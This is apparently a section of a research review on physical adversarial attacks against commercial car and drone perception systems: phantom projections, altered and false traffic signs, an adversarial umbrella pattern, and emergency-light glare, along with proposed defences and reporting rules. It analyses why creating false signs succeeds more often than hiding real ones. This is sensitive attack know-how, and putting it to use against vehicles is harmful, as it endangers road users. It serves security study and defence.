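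## Tests of commercial products and records from the road

Researchers usually can't inspect a production car's software, so they judge an attack by what the dashboard displays and how the car moves, but their results apply to products people use. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Altered speed-limit signs consistently deceived the car's system in real driving conditions.

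### Phantom images

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems with "phantoms", flat pictures of objects that they projected or displayed on a screen. They tested the system in a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, an add-on device that warns the driver but does not control the car. The camera records a phantom accurately, and the error arises when the software treats a picture of a pedestrian as a real one.

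On a closed road, the Tesla approached a projected pedestrian with its cruise control set to 29 kilometres an hour, and braked automatically, but only to 23. The car also had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, yet it braked with nothing solid in front of it. In another test, projected lane lines made the car steer towards the oncoming lane.

The researchers also measured how long a phantom road sign had to be visible. The Tesla detected the signs reliably only when they lasted more than about 400 milliseconds, and above that limit it detected all of roughly 100 presentations, though their summary refers to objects that appear for "a few milliseconds". The conditions were very favourable, with the signs projected onto a white screen 2 metres in front of the car. In a more realistic demonstration, a stop sign appeared for half a second in an advertisement on a roadside television screen,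 and a Tesla with a newer computer stopped in the middle of the road.

Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* describes how Mobileye and Tesla responded when the researchers contacted them in 2019. Mobileye reportedly saw "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because the system had seen an image of a street sign and should accept it. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had enabled an experimental stop-sign function by changing the car's configuration. The researchers replied that this change had not affected the braking or steering, and they left the stop-sign test out of that version of the paper. Both companies' replies are known only from the researchers' account, since neither company had answered Threatpost by publication.

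Mobileye's argument is reasonable for a device that only displays signs to a driver, who can see when a sign is part of an advertisement, but it is much less convincing for a car that brakes by itself.

As a defence, Nassi and colleagues proposed GhostBusters, which uses only the camera image to check whether each recognised sign is real. Four small neural networks examine the sign's brightness, surface, surroundings and apparent depth, and a fifth combines their outputs. It detected 99.4 per cent of phantoms at a threshold that produced no false alarms, and took about 1.2 milliseconds per sign.

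Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 1,700, and each false alarm might make the car ignore a real sign. Ignoring everything that the other sensors don't confirm would be even riskier. In *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot* (2020), Americans for BGU's repost of a *Wired* report, Nassi warns that such a system would probably have some accidents.

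These results don't show how a current Tesla would react, because the company has since switched to an end-to-end network. Later tests of commercial products have mostly used other methods.

### Hidden signs on four production cars

The original sign studies mostly tested their attacks on academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) retested three of these attacks, all meant to hide a sign from the software, on four production cars from 2023 and 2024. None of the original code was public, so the team reproduced the attacks as closely as it could. It designed each one against two academic models. The team does not say which car is which because of an agreement with the makers.

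The researchers placed stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park and drove past each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. In all three runs, every car displayed the unaltered signs it supported.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Car remembers this sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
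| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.7 per cent) worked, though both worked in all three runs. In the original papers, the same attacks had succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time on average against models they were not designed for. Those rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. One of the successful attacks had the lowest original rate, 18.9 per cent. The attack with the highest, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, although its paper had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

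With only three runs, an attack that succeeds 63 per cent of the time would still fail every time in about one test out of 20. The overall result is much more reliable than any single zero in the table, but some of the failed attacks may still work occasionally.

### How memory of a sign changes the outcome

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it, whereas an ordinary object tracker typically drops an undetected object within three seconds.

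To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection throughout the approach, because a single detection of about a second is enough for the car to remember it. Someone who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. If the approach contains m such opportunities and the attack succeeds in each with probability p, the chances of overall success are:

hiding a sign: pᵐ

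creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With a success rate per frame of p = 0.5 and five opportunities, the attacker hides a real sign 3 per cent of the time and creates a false one 97 per cent of the time.

The researchers' full formula uses a separate success rate for each range of distances. They applied it to outdoor measurements of one of the hiding attacks, in which the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. The attack succeeded in 56.8 per cent of frames on average, but the formula puts its chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach at only 6.6 per cent. The formula treats successive seconds as independent, so it probably understates that chance somewhat.

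Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. Every attack failed on C1, which did not keep signs in memory, while C2, the only car on which any attack worked, did. The cars' detectors may differ from the academic models in ways that affect the attacks.

The cars drove at 8 kilometres an hour for safety, which may also have helped them detect the signs. At that speed, they had up to 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away, compared with 4 to 5 seconds at 40 kilometres an hour. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of success in each second would hide the sign for all 22 seconds about 10 per cent of the time, but for 4 seconds about 66 per cent of the time. The retest is therefore weaker evidence about normal driving speeds.

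### False signs on production cars

If memory makes false signs easier to create, attacks that create them should do better on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* supports this with a test of patterns that people are meant to take for a logo or graffiti, but that the software detects as a traffic sign. The patterns deceived the sign recognition of cars from two leading brands 97 per cent of the time, across two types of sign and several positions.

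A false sign on the dashboard is a nuisance, but a car that acts on it could brake suddenly on a fast road. In a simulator, the researchers' attack caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while the older attacks caused none. The two studies used different attacks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

The same asymmetry affects defences. A defence against a hiding attack has to restore detection only once during the approach, while a defence against a false sign has to work every time. A car that has already stored the false sign may keep it until it has driven past.

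### Drones and disclosures to makers

In recent product tests, Xie and colleagues drew three consumer drones towards a patterned umbrella. They recorded the screen of one drone's remote controller, which showed the tracking box settle on a small part of the pattern as the drone descended towards the person holding the umbrella. This is good evidence that the pattern, rather than wind or a fault in the drone, caused the approach. In one demonstration, a drone came close enough for the person to capture it with a net gun.

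The researchers suspect that the two smaller drones crashed because, unlike the larger one, they do not check the tracking result. The researchers reported the weakness to the makers, but the paper does not describe any reply or fix.

Chen's 2023 slides, *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected and Autonomous Driving Systems*, report that earlier disclosures by the same group at the University of California, Irvine, led more than 30 companies to start investigations. This shows that the companies took the disclosures seriously, but not how many products were vulnerable, since an investigation may find no fault or lead to no fix.

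Members of that group also took part in the sign retest, the false-sign test and the drone flights. They have published results that count against earlier attacks as well as for new ones, which is reassuring, but tests by other groups would strengthen the evidence. None of these tests involved a robotaxi, which may carry lidar and detailed maps that the tested products lack.

### Emergency lights and ordinary errors

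Some conditions that could serve as an attack also occur every night without an attacker. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied one such condition, the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, because Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked ones in 16 documented crashes. Investigators had identified driver distraction as a primary cause, but according to the paper, neither the industry nor NHTSA had disclosed the technical causes.

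The researchers used the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance products to film a car with flashing lights, then ran four open-source object detectors on the footage. In video from a Tesla Model 3, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those of three detectors fell below 0.4 at times. The car can then drop out of the list of detected objects, and adding a tracker did not solve the problem. The effect occurred mainly in the dark.

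The researchers tested commercial cameras but not the makers' own detection software, which they could not access. They acknowledge that the Tesla crashes may have had other causes. NHTSA told them it knew of systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". Tesla replied that its programme for reporting security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

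Existing software for removing glare improved the pictures but hardly improved detection, and it was too slow for driving. Feldman and colleagues therefore trained a system that removes the flare and runs a second detector alongside the original. It raised average confidence by 0.20 with two of the detectors and processed 30 to 50 frames a second.

An attacker could switch on the same kind of lights deliberately. The camera would record the same glare, and only the person's intention would make it an attack. A prank is also hard to recognise from the image, since a person holding up a stop sign as a joke changes the scene in the same way as someone trying to cause a crash.

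Camera-based systems can make mistakes without unusual light or an attacker. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla mistook the white side of a truck for a bright sky, according to the *Wired* report. To confirm an attack, investigators would need evidence of a deliberate act, such as the altered object, a witness or an admission, and evidence that the act caused the vehicle's mistake.

### What the public record can show

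None of these product tests documents a malicious attack on a vehicle's camera perception outside research. In February 2020, the phantom-attack researchers told Threatpost that nobody had yet encountered one in the wild, but that statement covers only one type of attack and is more than six years old. The product tests were not designed to search crash reports, recall files or police records for attacks, so they cannot show whether one has happened since.

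Even a complete search that found nothing would be weak evidence that no attacks had occurred. Crash forms seldom include a question about tampering, and the raw camera images are rarely public. A driver whose car brakes for a phantom image that appears for half a second may see nothing unusual and report a software fault. If technical causes can remain undisclosed after 16 similar crashes, a single unexplained crash may well receive less attention.

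Recall files and vulnerability databases have a different limitation, which is that they describe weaknesses in products, not attacks on them. The 2015 Jeep recall, for example, followed a demonstration by researchers. A database of software vulnerabilities may also omit phantoms, because Mobileye did not consider them a vulnerability. The researchers who studied phantoms described them as a fundamental flaw in how developers train object detectors.

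Press and police accounts are more likely to mention a suspect or a motive, but reporters and officers can rarely examine the software. They may therefore describe a prank or a perception error as hacking, or miss an attack that looks like an ordinary crash.

An empty record is clearly better evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. If, for illustration, each attack had a 5 per cent chance of being recognised and made public, ten attacks would all go unrecorded about 60 per cent of the time, and a hundred attacks less than 1 per cent of the time.

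### What makers have to monitor and report

Vehicle makers hold much of the information that the public record lacks. UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for the approval of new vehicles in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. It requires makers to monitor their vehicles for attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, to respond to them, and to be able to analyse both attempted and successful attacks. At least once a year, makers must report the results, including relevant information on new attacks, to the approval authority.

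These reports go to the authority, not the public. How much they contain about camera attacks also depends on what a maker regards as an attack. A company that sees nothing wrong with its software accepting a projected sign may have nothing to report, and one that considers changes to the surroundings outside its security programme may not investigate them. The maker also has to notice the event, and a monitor designed to detect intrusions into the vehicle network would not react to a picture on a billboard.

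ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, starts from a model's errors, whereas the ratings under ISO/SAE 21434 depend on what an attacker would need. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 emphasises the link between those errors and failures of the whole vehicle, and the need to understand which kinds of input matter for safety. For example, a detector might do well on average but fail on parked emergency vehicles at night. A developer who examined those images separately could find the weakness without knowing whether a police officer or an attacker had switched on the lights.
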